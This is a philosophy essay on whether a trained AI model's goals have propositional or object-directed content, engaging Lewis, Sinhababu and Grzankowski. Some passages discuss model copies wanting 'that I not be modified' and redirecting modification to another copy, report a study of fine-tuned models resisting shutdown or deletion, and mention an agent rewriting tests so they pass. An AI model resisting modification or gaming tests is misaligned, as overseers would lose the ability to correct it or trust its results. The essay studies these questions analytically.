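# Whether a Trained Model's Goals Must Have Propositional Content

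## What it means to say that a model has a goal

To ascribe a goal to a system is to claim that it has a particular aim, usually to explain or predict what it does. People routinely ascribe goals to one another, and they now do the same with AI systems. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, to fix a bug. The agent changes some code, runs the tests, gets an error and changes the code again. The programmer explains this behavior by saying that the agent wants the tests to pass.

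That remark has two readings. On the first, the agent wants it to be the case that the tests pass. On the second, the agent is drawn to a kind of thing, passing tests, roughly as a person may be drawn to chocolate. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether any attitudes are directed at things in this way, and whether such attitudes could explain what anyone does. Most of their examples are people and animals.

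Whether a language model wants anything at all is also in dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat it as an open question whether such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions, and look for the answer in the systems' internal representations and dispositions to act. It helps to ask what the content of a model's goal would be before settling this question, because the content of a supposed goal affects what would count as evidence for it.

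### Propositions, attitudes and satisfaction conditions

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. If one person reports in English that all the tests in a coding agent's project pass, and another reports the same thing in French, their sentences express the same proposition.

A propositional attitude is a state whose content is a proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Pia, who hopes that it will rain. If the coding agent wants the tests to pass, it also has a propositional attitude. Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is fulfilled when the world matches it. So a desire has a satisfaction condition, which is whatever would have to be the case for it to be fulfilled. Someone's desire for recognition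 from their teammates is fulfilled only if the teammates recognise them. The agent's goal that the tests pass is fulfilled if and only if they pass, however long it worked on them.

An objectual attitude is directed at a thing, a kind or a property and does not have a proposition as its content. Grzankowski's *Non-Propositional Attitudes* (2013) gives the examples of Indiana Jones fearing snakes and Antony loving Cleopatra. A similar example for a model would be a chatbot that turns every conversation towards poetry, so that its users say it loves poetry. Grzankowski sets these attitudes apart because the usual questions about when a state is true, accurate or satisfied seem misplaced when asked of, for example, John's love for Bill.

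He turns this into a test. An attitude is propositional just in case, whenever someone bears it to a proposition *p*, the truth of *p* would make things as that person hopes (or believes, or wants) them to be. Hoping that the meeting ends early passes the test. Liking the proposition that two is prime, as one might have a favourite theorem, fails it, even though a proposition is what one likes. It is therefore the content of a state that matters here, and the category of thing at which the state points can mislead. (Grzankowski says that objectual attitudes have objects and no content at all. Other writers say that the thing itself is the content. The difference is mostly verbal.)

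Self-locating, or *de se*, contents are about oneself as oneself. If two copies of an agent race each other, each with the goal "that I finish first", different outcomes would fulfil the two goals even though the wording is the same. David Lewis proposed that the content in such cases is a property, such as finishing first, which the subject ascribes to itself. A property is not strictly a proposition, but the subject either has it or lacks it, so a self-locating goal still has a satisfaction condition. Grzankowski groups such contents with propositional ones for that reason.

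Propositionalism is the view that all attitudes that are about something are fundamentally propositional. Objectualism is the view that some attitudes are directed at things and cannot be reduced to propositional attitudes. Most objectualists accept that there are propositional attitudes too.

### How developers train a model and run it as an agent

A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turn an input into an output. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network receives stretches of text from an enormous corpus and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "To be or not to", it should learn to give "be" a high probability. An algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the network's predictions and adjusts the weights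 slightly to reduce it. The resulting model continues text well but is bad at following instructions.

In posttraining, developers adapt this network for use. They train it further on curated examples of requests with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its outputs, so that the responses people prefer become more likely. They can also automate the reward. For a coding model, a program can run tests on the model's code and return a high score if the tests pass.

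The trained model takes in text and puts out text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a larger program that feeds it observations, stores records and carries out the actions it writes down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call such systems language agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program logs the inhabitant's observations in a file, then prompts the model to score the memories by importance, generalise about the character's values and relationships, and finally write a plan for the day. One inhabitant had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plan.

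### The training objective, the instruction and the model's own goal

A model's training objective does not determine what its goal is. The objective is a quantity, such as prediction error or reward, that an algorithm lowered or raised by changing the model's weights. It is part of how the model came to be as it is, but nothing needs to compute it once training is over. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Part of the mistake is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of the system. They are discussing abilities such as reasoning, but the inference is no better for goals. A pupil rewarded for good marks may end up caring about marks, the subject, or the teachers' approval, and we cannot tell which from the school's grading policy.

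Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, reaches a similar result by asking what an observer could predict by ascribing a goal to a model. If observers treat a chatbot as aiming to predict the next word, then to predict any particular answer they must also credit it with very detailed beliefs about sequences of words. They might as well reason from its design and training. Frankish thinks it more useful to treat the chatbot as wanting to play the "chat game", which means responding to text in ways that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation.

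The instruction in the prompt is also distinct. It is text in the model's input, and it can change while the weights stay fixed. On Frankish's account, an instruction works like an ad hoc change to the rules of the game. A good move might be a piece of fiction in one session and a reply in verse in another, but the desire to play stays the same.

A goal of the model itself would be a state of the system that explains what it does, including why it acts on instructions when it does. Such a goal could have the same content as the instruction. Philosophers disagree about whether an instruction can simply become the agent's own goal. Patrick Butlin, whose position Millière and Buckner report, holds that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, the system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have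 acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language agents don't meet the last condition, because designers give them their goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require less. On most of the theories of desire they consider, the party planner wants the party, even though the goal came from a text that somebody wrote for it.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cognitive science task in which participants choose their own goals. People explored gradually, learned to achieve goals and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly. Different models behaved differently, but repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Since all the models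 did the same task, the differences between them must come from the trained systems. It is less clear that these systems have goals, because a habit of repeating whatever worked would produce the same behavior.

### Grammar, content and explanation

Suppose the coding agent does have a goal of its own. The remark that it "wants passing tests" then raises three questions that people often confuse with one another: what grammatical form the remark has, what content the state it reports has, and what an explanation of the agent's behaviour needs.

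Some reports of desire contain no that-clause. "Molly desires cake" has a noun after the verb, and "The baby desires to be held" has an infinitive. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the states reported are not propositional. Others, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, reply that such reports contain a hidden clause, or that the form of a report is a poor guide to the state it reports.

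W. V. Quine's treatment of "I want a sloop", which Grzankowski reconstructs, shows how a noun can turn into a clause. The sentence is ambiguous. The speaker may have one particular boat in mind, or any sloop might do. Quine wanted to write both readings in first-order logic, where "∃x" means "there is some x such that". The reading with a particular boat is simple enough:

∃x (x is a sloop & I want x)

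For the reading on which any sloop will do, the quantifier has to go inside the wanting:

I want (∃x (x is a sloop))

But this only says that I want there to be sloops, and a person who wants a sloop is rarely content with their existing somewhere. So Quine added a verb:

I want (∃x (x is a sloop & I have x))

The object of wanting is now a complete proposition, that I have a sloop, but the logical notation requires this because a quantifier in it must have a predicate. Richard Montague later developed a semantics in which "want" can combine directly with a noun phrase, so the sentence needs no concealed clause. Even on Quine's approach, someone has to choose the verb. "Have" is natural for boats, but the choice is less obvious for passing tests. The agent might want there to be passing tests, to produce them, or to see a report of them.

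So a noun after the verb does not show that the state lacks propositional content. Merricks (2009), in *Propositional Attitudes?*, argues that desire and fear are never propositional attitudes, even where a that-clause fully expresses their content. If he is right, a that-clause does not show that a state has propositional content either. Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, holds instead that "Jenny desires chocolate" is shorthand for a proposition that listeners fill in. They disagree about content, and collecting more sentences is unlikely to settle the matter. The way programmers talk about models is even weaker evidence, because people learned to talk about wanting long before models existed.

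To explain behaviour, many philosophers use a definition from Robert Stalnaker, quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, on which someone desires that P if they are inclined to do whatever would, supposing their beliefs are true, tend to make it the case that P. P has to be a proposition, because "make it the case that one eats chocolate" makes sense and "make it the case that chocolate" does not. Anyone who explains behaviour with this notion of desire therefore already assumes that desires have propositional content. It does not follow that every good explanation must use this notion. An observer may also need a proposition to say what the system will do even though the state inside the system is something simpler. These possibilities matter most for views such as interpretationism, on which having a desire is a matter of being well explained by it.

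### What depends on the answer

If we ascribe goals to a system to predict its behaviour, a goal's content should narrow down what the system will do next. Frankish shows that ascribing beliefs can help in this way. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. If we credit the model with that belief, we can also predict that it will name Berdychiv when asked where Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. But Frankish concludes that chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". He finds almost no desires to ascribe to them beyond the wish to play the chat game, because further desires would not help predict what they do.

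But he was writing about systems that only exchange text. He credits people with more desires because their talk is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour. A coding agent also edits files and runs programs, so by his reasoning it may have more goals, since there is more behaviour to explain. Which outcome such a system's goal is about matters in practice, and Sinhababu's main complaint against objectualism is that naming a thing doesn't specify the outcome.

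Welfare depends on content in another way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may already have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. Part of their case rests on desire satisfactionism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that its subject gets what it wants. Applying the theory requires knowing what the subject wants and whether it has come about. If a state has no satisfaction conditions, there is no fact about whether the world has fulfilled it, so on this theory it can't raise or lower the subject's welfare. A person who is drawn to chocolate might get it by eating it, owning it or selling it, and specifying which of these would fulfill the attraction means stating a satisfaction condition.

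The party planner shows why the exact content of a desire matters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that for a language agent, desiring P is having a sentence of the form "You desire that P" in its memory file. The goal they report, "planning a Valentine's Day party", names an activity and has no that-clause. If the agent desires that it plan a party, planning one fulfils the desire even if nobody comes. If it desires that a successful party take place, the desire is frustrated if nobody comes. If it desires that it be the host, the desire is frustrated if somebody else hosts, even if the party is a success. The agent's behaviour up to the evening of the party might fit all three readings, but whether the day in Smallville went well for the agent depends on which one is right.

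Fulfilling a desire may not be enough for welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take up Chris Heathwood's distinction between wanting something in the behavioural sense, such as being merely disposed to try to get it, and being genuinely attracted to it. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction bears on welfare, which excludes compulsions. Attraction determines which desires count, but the theory still needs a satisfaction condition to determine when one of them has been fulfilled, even though Heathwood's phrase "attracted to the thing" sounds objectual. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it chose the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, but not when the action is rote habit.

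Someone who thinks the agent's attitudes are entirely objectual, but still wants to say it has welfare, would need another theory of welfare. Hedonism, on which pleasure makes a life go well, is an awkward choice. If pleasure is a felt quality of experience, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents probably have none. If pleasure consists in being pleased that something is so, it is a propositional attitude, which this person thinks the agent lacks.

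## The argument that explaining behaviour needs propositional content

Sinhababu's complaint that naming a thing doesn't specify an outcome has an older source. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, begins with the different things people say they expect. When he hears small feet around his own house, he expects Bruce, who is a cat. In another house he might expect a cat, but no particular one. He also expects winter, expects to shovel snow, and expects that people will one day live on at least five planets. If grammar is any guide, the objects of expectation include an animal, a season, an activity and a state of affairs, and the objects of desire are just as mixed. Lewis suggests that the objects all belong to one category and that our reports of them are elliptical, leaving out something the listener can fill in.

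He gives three reasons for wanting a single category. If what he expects is a cat but no particular cat, then the object of his expectation seems to be an incomplete animal, and somebody has to explain what kind of thing that is. The proposition that some cat or other is about to turn up raises no such problem. A proposition also tells us more. Someone who wants a cat most likely wants the company of one, but they might want to be the legal owner of one, and "wants a cat" fits both. (Lewis is careful to say that the report is underspecified here, while the want usually isn't. Few people have the unspecific want that they either own a cat or enjoy its company.)

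The most important reason, he thinks, is that attitudes combine to cause behaviour, and we can't say anything systematic about how they do so without mentioning logical relations between their objects. Suppose a man wants to be out of the rain and believes that if he enters the shop he will be out of the rain. We can see why he tends to enter the shop, because what he wants is also part of what he believes. If the object of his want were dryness, or the shop, we would need a further explanation of how it connects with the belief.

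### Properties in place of propositions

Lewis then amends the consensus he has described. He takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds where it is true, and a property to be the set of possible beings that have it. Every proposition has a matching property, that of living in a world where the proposition is true. So if somebody wants a certain glue to dissolve in acetone, we can just as well say that they want to live in a world where it does. But not every property has a matching proposition. Some inhabitants of our world are on roofs and others aren't, so no set of worlds corresponds to the property of being on a roof.

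Lewis needs these extra properties because of cases like his two gods, who live in the same world and know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. So each god lacks some knowledge, even though there are no true propositions left for him to learn. Desire works the same way. Suppose that both gods want exactly the world they live in. If one of them then came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than he did before, without wanting any further proposition to be true. Lewis concludes that all beliefs and desires, not only the self-locating ones, have properties as their objects, so that to desire something is to want to have a property.

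This makes it a little odd for Sinhababu to claim Lewis as an ally. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, calls Lewis's view the "property theory" and presents it as an alternative to the orthodox view that the contents of attitudes are propositions. But Sinhababu cares that a desire's content specifies a relation between the subject and the thing desired, and the property of eating chocolate does this as well as the proposition that one eats chocolate. Lewis is also happy for others to use sentence-like objects, provided these can contain words like "I".

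An attitude can have a property as its object without being propositional in this broad sense. Grzankowski, in *A Relational Theory of Non-Propositional Attitudes*, treats fearing, liking and loving as relations to properties, but counts them as non-propositional. In Lewis's theory the subject wants to have the property, whereas someone who fears snakes is not thereby afraid of being a snake.

### "That I not be modified"

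Suppose that developers are running two copies of a model, A and B, and will modify exactly one of them. Each copy has a goal that it would put into words as "that I not be modified". There are four possibilities to consider:

| | The subject is copy A | The subject is copy B |
|---|---|---|
| The developers modify A | Bad | Good |
| The developers modify B | Good | Bad |

(Lewis gives a larger table of this kind for an amnesiac who is lost in one of two libraries and must decide whether the way out is up or down.) Each of the two rows is a possible world, and the goal picks out one cell in each. The object of the goal therefore cannot be a set of worlds, because then each row would have to be good or bad as a whole. W. V. Quine proposed treating such cells as "centred worlds", which are worlds with a marked position, and Lewis points out that a class of centred worlds amounts to a property.

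Lewis thinks that decision theory can take this change in its stride. On a standard version, the desirability of an option *X* is the average utility *U* of the possibilities that *X* leaves open, weighted by their probability *P*:

V(X) = Σ P(c | X) · U(c)

The only change is that *c* now ranges over centred worlds. Let good cells have a utility of 1 and bad ones 0. A copy that is certain the developers will modify A, but thinks it is equally likely to be A or B, gives this prospect a value of ½. It knows which world it is in but not which copy it is.

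We could try to restore ordinary propositions by saying that A wants A to be left alone and B wants B to be left alone. Lewis considers a similar move for belief, using John Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every respect that matters to what he believes. If we still assign them different beliefs, we are no longer describing anything in their heads, and for Lewis the main purpose of assigning objects to attitudes is to describe states of the head by what they cause. Copies of a model are a cleaner example than Heimson because, given the same weights and input, they perform the same computation (leaving aside random sampling). An engineer who looked inside for the goal would therefore find the same thing in both.

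The self-locating content also affects what we should predict. Suppose A finds a way to redirect the modification to B. A has a reason to do this if its goal is that it not be modified itself, but not if its goal is that as few copies as possible be modified, because the developers will modify one copy either way. The description "doesn't want to be modified" fits both goals, so it isn't enough to predict whether A will redirect the modification.

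Lewis assumes we know who the subject is, though he allows that it is sometimes a momentary slice of a person, as when someone lying awake wonders what time it is. With language models there are several candidates. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, studied what happens when training supplies an answer. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when that thing would end. Some variants learned that they were their weights, others that they were the running process, and others that they were their model family, objective or preferences. Hao and Ho removed anything from the dialogues that stated or implied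 a preference.

They then asked each variant whether an identical deployment, running elsewhere, was itself. The untrained models said yes in fewer than 1% of their responses, the weights variants in 70%, and the process variants never. In another scenario a maintainer proposes to shut down the model's deployment, delete its parameters there and give its work to a substitute. These are the approval rates, averaged over the five models:

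| | Substitute is an identical deployment | Substitute is an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 47% | 58% |
| Trained to identify with their weights | 74% | 18% |
| Trained to identify with the running process | 11% | 5% |

If the weights variants have a goal of not coming to an end, then among copies of a single model that goal works much like the ordinary proposition that these weights survive somewhere. The same outcome would fulfil it for every copy. For the process variants the goal stays self-locating, since one process can survive while another ends. These results are forced choices in made-up scenarios, from models trained with a single random seed, so they are weak evidence about what an agent with real tools would do. But they do show that a model's answer to "what am I?" can change which outcomes it accepts.

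They also give some support to Lewis's point about causes. Hao and Ho found that the weights variants rejected a proposal to delete every copy of their weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did, while the process variants rejected termination of the process 52 points more often. Variants mostly became less resistant to losing attributes they did not identify with. Since the training dialogues contained no preferences, one natural explanation is that the models already had some tendency to avoid their own ending, and training changed what they took their ending to be. On this explanation, the goal and the new belief are linked because "I end" occurs in both. Another possibility is that training made the models favour any option that spared whatever the dialogues had discussed. The substitution scenario counts against this, because the weights variants mostly agreed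 to have their parameters deleted when an identical deployment would remain.

### Sinhababu's two arguments

Sinhababu directs two arguments against objectualism about desire. His first is about when two people have the same desire.

(J1) If objectualism is true, the content of a desire for a thing is just that thing.

(J2) People whose desires have the same content have the same desire.

(J3) Jenny wants to make love to Johnny Depp, and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. Both of them desire Johnny Depp.

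(J4) So if objectualism is true, Jenny and Charles have the same desire.

(J5) Jenny and Charles do not have the same desire.

(J6) So objectualism about desire is false.

The propositional view avoids this difficulty because Jenny desires that she make love to Depp, while Charles desires that he eat Depp. An objectualist might say that they share a desire but have different reasons for it. Sinhababu answers that the difference in their reasons must come from some difference in their psychology, and that the best account of this difference is that they desire different propositions. Saying that Jenny believes Depp would be a good lover while Charles believes he would be a good dinner doesn't help the objectualist, since being a good dinner matters to Charles only because he wants to eat Depp.

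His second argument is about explaining behaviour, and its main character is a dog.

(R1) An account of what a subject desires should tell us what the subject will try to do.

(R2) Rover tries to eat the meat and to mate with Lassie. He doesn't try to eat Lassie or to mate with the meat.

(R3) "Rover desires the meat" and "Rover desires Lassie" don't tell us which of these things he will try.

(R4) "Rover desires that he eat the meat" and "Rover desires that he mate with Lassie" do tell us.

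(R5) So the contents of Rover's desires are propositional.

Sinhababu thinks desires should also explain what pleases us and what we pay attention to, and that the same reasoning applies there. He suspects the second argument accounts for the first. We ascribe desires in order to explain people, so we count two desires as the same when they would explain the same things.

Paul Thagard, a philosopher who defends objectualism about desire, thinks most mammals couldn't have desires with contents like these, because they show no sign of recognising themselves in mirrors and can't represent abstract relations such as causation. A dog could hardly desire *that he himself eat the meat*. Sinhababu replies that Thagard is asking too much, and that the dog doesn't need a concept of eating to have this desire. Whatever makes the dog eat the meat, instead of putting it in another dog's mouth, is part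 of what makes his desire a desire that he eat it.

The reply makes it easy for a trained model to have propositional goals, since we can say that a coding agent wants the tests to pass without first finding a representation of "passing" inside it. It also makes (R5) a weaker conclusion than it looks. If any mechanism that reliably leads to eating counts as a desire that one eat, then the claim that Rover's desire has propositional content means little more than that he has such a mechanism. Anyone who thinks content is a feature of the inner state, which we might discover by examining that state, will want a further argument.

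An objectualist can also challenge (R3) by moving the relation out of the content and into the attitude, so that Rover has one kind of attitude, desiring-to-eat, towards the meat and another, desiring-to-mate-with, towards Lassie. The objects are just the meat and Lassie, but we can still predict what he'll do. Sinhababu objects that we would need a separate kind of attitude for eating, wearing, owning, hiring, smoking and so on. Propositionalists need many propositions, but everybody in this debate already needs those for belief. He adds that desiring-to-eat and desiring-to-wear both motivate us, please us when we imagine fulfilling them, and direct our attention. We would expect this resemblance if both are desires, but it needs explaining if they are separate kinds of attitude.

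These are good objections, but they concern only simplicity. "The agent seeks-to-produce passing tests" lets us predict behaviour as well as "the agent wants to produce passing tests" does. Sinhababu's dog example shows that the explanation must include a relation to the object somewhere. To show that the relation belongs in the content, he needs the comparison with belief, and Lewis's point about causes is more useful for this than the count of attitudes. If "that I eat the meat" is the content of a desire, it can also be part of a belief about what will happen if one opens the cupboard, and one general rule covers every such case. With split attitudes, we would need one rule for desiring-to-eat, another for desiring-to-wear, and so on.

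### Grzankowski's replies

Grzankowski's *Limits of Propositionalism* is a direct answer to Sinhababu. It takes up the case of Jenny and Charles with a different verb:

Jenny likes Depp.

Charles likes Depp.

So Jenny and Charles like the same thing.

With *L* for liking, the inference goes from *L(j, d)* and *L(c, d)* to ∃x (*L(j, x)* & *L(c, x)*). It is hard to see how this could be invalid, since the premises relate two people to one object and the conclusion is that both are related to some object. Grzankowski can also explain why we hesitate to accept it. People have propositional likings as well. Jenny and Charles like the same object but differ in their propositional likings, and the details about the fan and the cannibal draw our attention to that difference.

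This reply is aimed at (J5), the claim that the two don't share an attitude. If it's right, an objectualist about liking can say that they share one attitude but differ in others. Sinhababu can hardly object to the form of the inference, because propositionalists rely on it themselves. Crawford (2014), in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?*, discusses the propositionalist argument that if Maggie and Tom both believe that Philip is reading, then there is something they both believe, and that this must be a proposition. Sinhababu has to claim instead that "Jenny likes Depp" doesn't have the form *L(j, d)*, because it is short for something longer.

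However, the validity of the inference is not enough to show that objectualists are right. Crawford argues that the thing Maggie and Tom both believe could be a type of mental act, predicating something of something, and that we can't tell from the logic alone whether it is a proposition. Similarly, Grzankowski notes that the inference about Depp would still be valid if Jenny's liking him depended entirely on her propositional attitudes. So he has answered an argument against objectual liking but has not yet given one for it.

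Grzankowski has a stronger case against the claim that such reports are elliptical. "Sally wants a sloop", like Quine's sentence, has a reading on which any sloop would do. "Bill fears a man" seems not to have one, since if Bill fears a man we can ask which man. (Sentences like "Bill likes a good cheese" are an exception, but they describe a general habit.) By contrast, "Jones fears that a disease will kill him" can be true although Jones has no particular disease in mind. So if "Jones fears a disease" were short for a sentence with a that-clause, it should have this unspecific reading too, and it doesn't. Grzankowski expects the same problem with any clause a propositionalist might supply. He admits that only checking every case would confirm this, but his examples with fearing, liking, loving and hating all fit his prediction. A propositionalist can still say that facts about liking *depend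 on* propositional attitudes, even though the sentences don't translate. That would preserve propositionalism as a view about minds, but it gives up Sinhababu's reason for rejecting the inference about Depp.

Grzankowski replies to the argument about Rover that objectualists are expansionists, meaning that they accept all the propositional attitudes Sinhababu accepts and some non-propositional ones too. If explaining why Rover eats the meat requires a propositional desire, they can appeal to one. This reply is consistent with (R1) to (R4), and even with (R5). It rejects only the inference from a conclusion about desire to the general thesis that all attitudes are propositional.

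Sinhababu could still say that the additional attitudes add nothing to explanations of behaviour. Grzankowski answers with everyday examples. Lex Luthor avoids the Fortress of Solitude because he fears Superman, who he suspects is inside. Bill and John each want to go to the bar because the other is going, but Bill loves John, while John hates Bill. Each wants to be where the other is, and we cite Bill's love and John's hatred to explain why. Sinhababu would treat these explanations as elliptical too, so how much they support Grzankowski depends on the argument about unspecific readings.

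A third reply is to (R4), the claim that propositional reports tell us what the subject will try to do. Charles wants to eat Depp, but he might not be satisfied if Depp arrived covered in wasabi. Jenny might not be satisfied if Depp talked to her but was unpleasant. So "Charles desires that he eat Depp" doesn't fully specify what he wants either. Grzankowski calls this a shared problem and says it doesn't favour his own side. If propositionalists can explain the wasabi case by citing Charles's other desires, so can objectualists.

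That concession seems right, and it limits what the wasabi example can show. Sinhababu only needs propositional reports, even incomplete ones, to explain behaviour better than reports that just name an object. The report "that he eat Depp" does at least rule out that the desire is to wear him.

The wasabi problem arises in practice when we ascribe goals to a coding agent. "The agent wants the tests to pass" leaves open whether the agent would count it as success if it rewrote the tests so that any code passed them. Lewis's distinction between an underspecified report and an unspecific want helps here. If the agent would accept any way of getting the tests to pass, including that one, its goal may be as unspecific as the report. If it rejects that one and keeps repairing the code, the report left something out, perhaps that the tests pass *because the code is correct*. We correct the report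 by adding to the proposition. If we added another object instead, such as correct code, we would still face the original question of what the agent is going to do with it.

### What Grzankowski concedes about desire

Grzankowski switched from "desires" to "likes" because he thinks that objectualists who believe in desires without propositional content may well be mistaken. He writes that if the definitive role of desire is to motivate, or to determine when a subject will be satisfied, then we will always need propositional desires, "just as Sinhababu holds". He would rather objectualists defended their view with fearing, liking, loving and hating.

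He also thinks that the linguistic evidence on desire favours Sinhababu. "Sally will want a car tomorrow" can mean either that she will have the desire tomorrow or that she will desire to have a car at that time. An unspoken "to have" would explain this ambiguity, since "tomorrow" could then modify either verb. "Wants a sloop" also has the unspecific reading that a that-clause would give it, so the test that counts against hidden clauses after "fears" doesn't count against them after "wants". Grammar is limited evidence, as it was with Quine's sloop, but here it supports the same conclusion as the argument about Rover.

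The concession applies to much of what we say about goals. We ascribe a goal to a system to explain what it does, and we expect there to be some outcome that would fulfil it. Those are the two roles Grzankowski mentions. So if an observer explains an agent's behaviour by saying that its goal is passing tests, "passing tests" has to be short for something like "that these tests pass" or "that I produce code that passes". Sinhababu would count this content as propositional even if it is self-locating, as it is for the copies that don't want to be modified.

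One way to resist the argument is to deny that motivation and satisfaction define desire. Grzankowski himself says we ought to question whether they do, although he doesn't pursue it. Someone who thought desire was a kind of attraction could hold that an agent desires passing tests, without giving that desire propositional content. But they would then need something else to explain why the agent edits the code when it could just read old test reports, and whatever they chose would play the explanatory role we wanted a goal to play.

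The other way to respond to the argument is to grant that goals are propositional and ask where they come from. Take the chatbot that turns every conversation towards poetry. To predict that it will steer a question about gardening towards verse, we have to credit it with a goal such as that the conversation be about poetry. Its users may also be right that it likes poetry, if the liking explains why it has this goal, why it quotes poems in its code comments, and why it picks a poet when asked to invent a character. A propositionalist will say that "liking poetry" is only a name for that collection of goals. The example of Rover and the meat doesn't settle this disagreement.

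## The case for attitudes directed at things

Michelle Montague thinks a liking can come before the goals it produces. Her "Against Propositionalism" (2007) argues that some attitudes are irreducibly directed at things. Her main example is liking, since one just likes chocolate, or Marmite, or certain pictures in a museum. According to Sinhababu, she accepts that beliefs are propositional and doesn't directly attack the same claim about desires, but she holds that desires depend on liking for their existence and that no propositional analysis of liking will succeed. If that is true of people, and the chatbot that keeps returning to poetry is like them in this respect, then "liking poetry" could name the source of its goals and not just the collection of them.

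Talbot Brewer objects to propositionalism about desire. People mostly use "desire" with a noun ("a Harley-Davidson") or an infinitive ("to travel"), and he doubts that we can always translate either into a desire *that* something be so without losing some of its meaning. Thagard, who thinks dogs can't have propositional desires, says, "Animals desire food, not that they should have food." He adds that the same is usually true of humans, because our hunger probably has the same structure as theirs.

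Franz Brentano, in the nineteenth century, went further than any of them. Grzankowski and Montague explain in *Non-Propositional Intentionality* that he took even belief to be directed at things. For him, to believe that there are black swans is to believe *in* black swans, and the commitment to their existence belongs to the attitude of believing, not to its content. John Searle goes less far. In 1983 he argued that every attitude sets conditions that the world may or may not meet, and so needs a proposition to state them, but he now makes an exception for boredom. Someone can be bored by a friend's complaints about the weather, but they can also be bored by the friend, and that boredom sets no conditions for the world to meet.

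Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. The example of Rover and the meat is a problem for Thagard, but Montague can accept what Sinhababu says about Rover's desires and still hold that Rover has those desires because he likes meat.

### Liking Sally and fearing snakes

Grzankowski, in *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional*, separates two things that a propositionalist might say about liking and fearing:

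(A) We can analyse any attitude towards a thing in terms of the subject's propositional attitudes.

(B) Any attitude towards a thing depends on the subject's propositional attitudes, so two subjects can't differ in what they like or fear unless they also differ in some propositional attitude.

Against (A), he supposes that Tom likes Sally. This might mean that Tom likes that Sally is nice. But Tom is a masochist who sees her niceness as a hurdle in their relationship, and he likes her anyway. More generally, we could say that a person likes *y* if and only if there is some feature *F* such that they like that *y* is *F*. This condition is too easy to meet, because someone can like that a rival is moving abroad without liking the rival.

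Sinhababu agrees that these analyses fail, but he thinks the reason is that they use one relation for every object, when a propositionalist is free to use eating for chocolate and riding for motorcycles. He suggests that someone likes a state of affairs if perceiving or imagining it gives them pleasure. A motorcyclist enjoys daydreaming about riding a motorcycle down the highway, but not about eating one. This is a reasonable account of liking to ride motorcycles, but it doesn't yet explain liking Sally, and he admits that he has no formula for getting from one to the other. He says only that love might be a rich collection of propositional attitudes, including the desire that the beloved be happy, and that nobody should be confident until we have a fuller theory of how lovers think and act.

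He does better with two of Montague's other examples. He suggests that to miss Athens is to believe that one has left Athens and to have an unsatisfied desire to be there, and that to mourn a brother is to be sad that he is dead. These analyses are plausible because missing and mourning each involve a particular state of affairs, an absence or a death. Liking involves no such state of affairs, so it is the better example for an objectualist.

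Grzankowski's case against (B) involves two creatures, Adam and Barry. They have lived identical lives, received the same information and had the same conscious thoughts, and neither has met a snake. But natural selection gave Adam a disposition to fear snakes and gave Barry none. So Adam fears snakes and Barry doesn't, although by all our usual evidence they have the same propositional attitudes. Sinhababu replies that Adam's fright would grow as a snake came closer, but wouldn't depend on whether the snake was coiled in the shape of the letter "d". Sinhababu concludes that Adam has an innate fear *of being near snakes*, which is propositional.

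That describes Adam's fright more accurately than "fears snakes" does. But it relies on the same generous standard Sinhababu applied to the dog, and someone who wants more than a reliable mechanism before ascribing a propositional attitude will think Adam has only a disposition. The same disagreement could arise over two models whose transcripts match so far, if training gave one a tendency that no prompt has yet triggered.

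### The readings that a that-clause brings back

Sinhababu holds that reports like "Jones fears a disease" are short for reports with a that-clause. The argument against this in *Limits of Propositionalism* turns on the missing unspecific reading, and it is easier to assess once we write out the logical forms. "Jones fears a disease" has only the reading on which there is a particular disease:

∃x (x is a disease & Jones fears x)

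Now suppose that this sentence is short for "Jones fears that a disease will kill him". The longer sentence has two readings:

∃x (x is a disease & Jones fears that x will kill him)

Jones fears that (∃x (x is a disease & x will kill him))

The short sentence can't have the last of these readings, so the two sentences are not equivalent. Changing the clause won't help, because any that-clause contains a whole sentence, and a phrase like "a disease" can take its scope inside that sentence. Grzankowski calls this problem overprediction.

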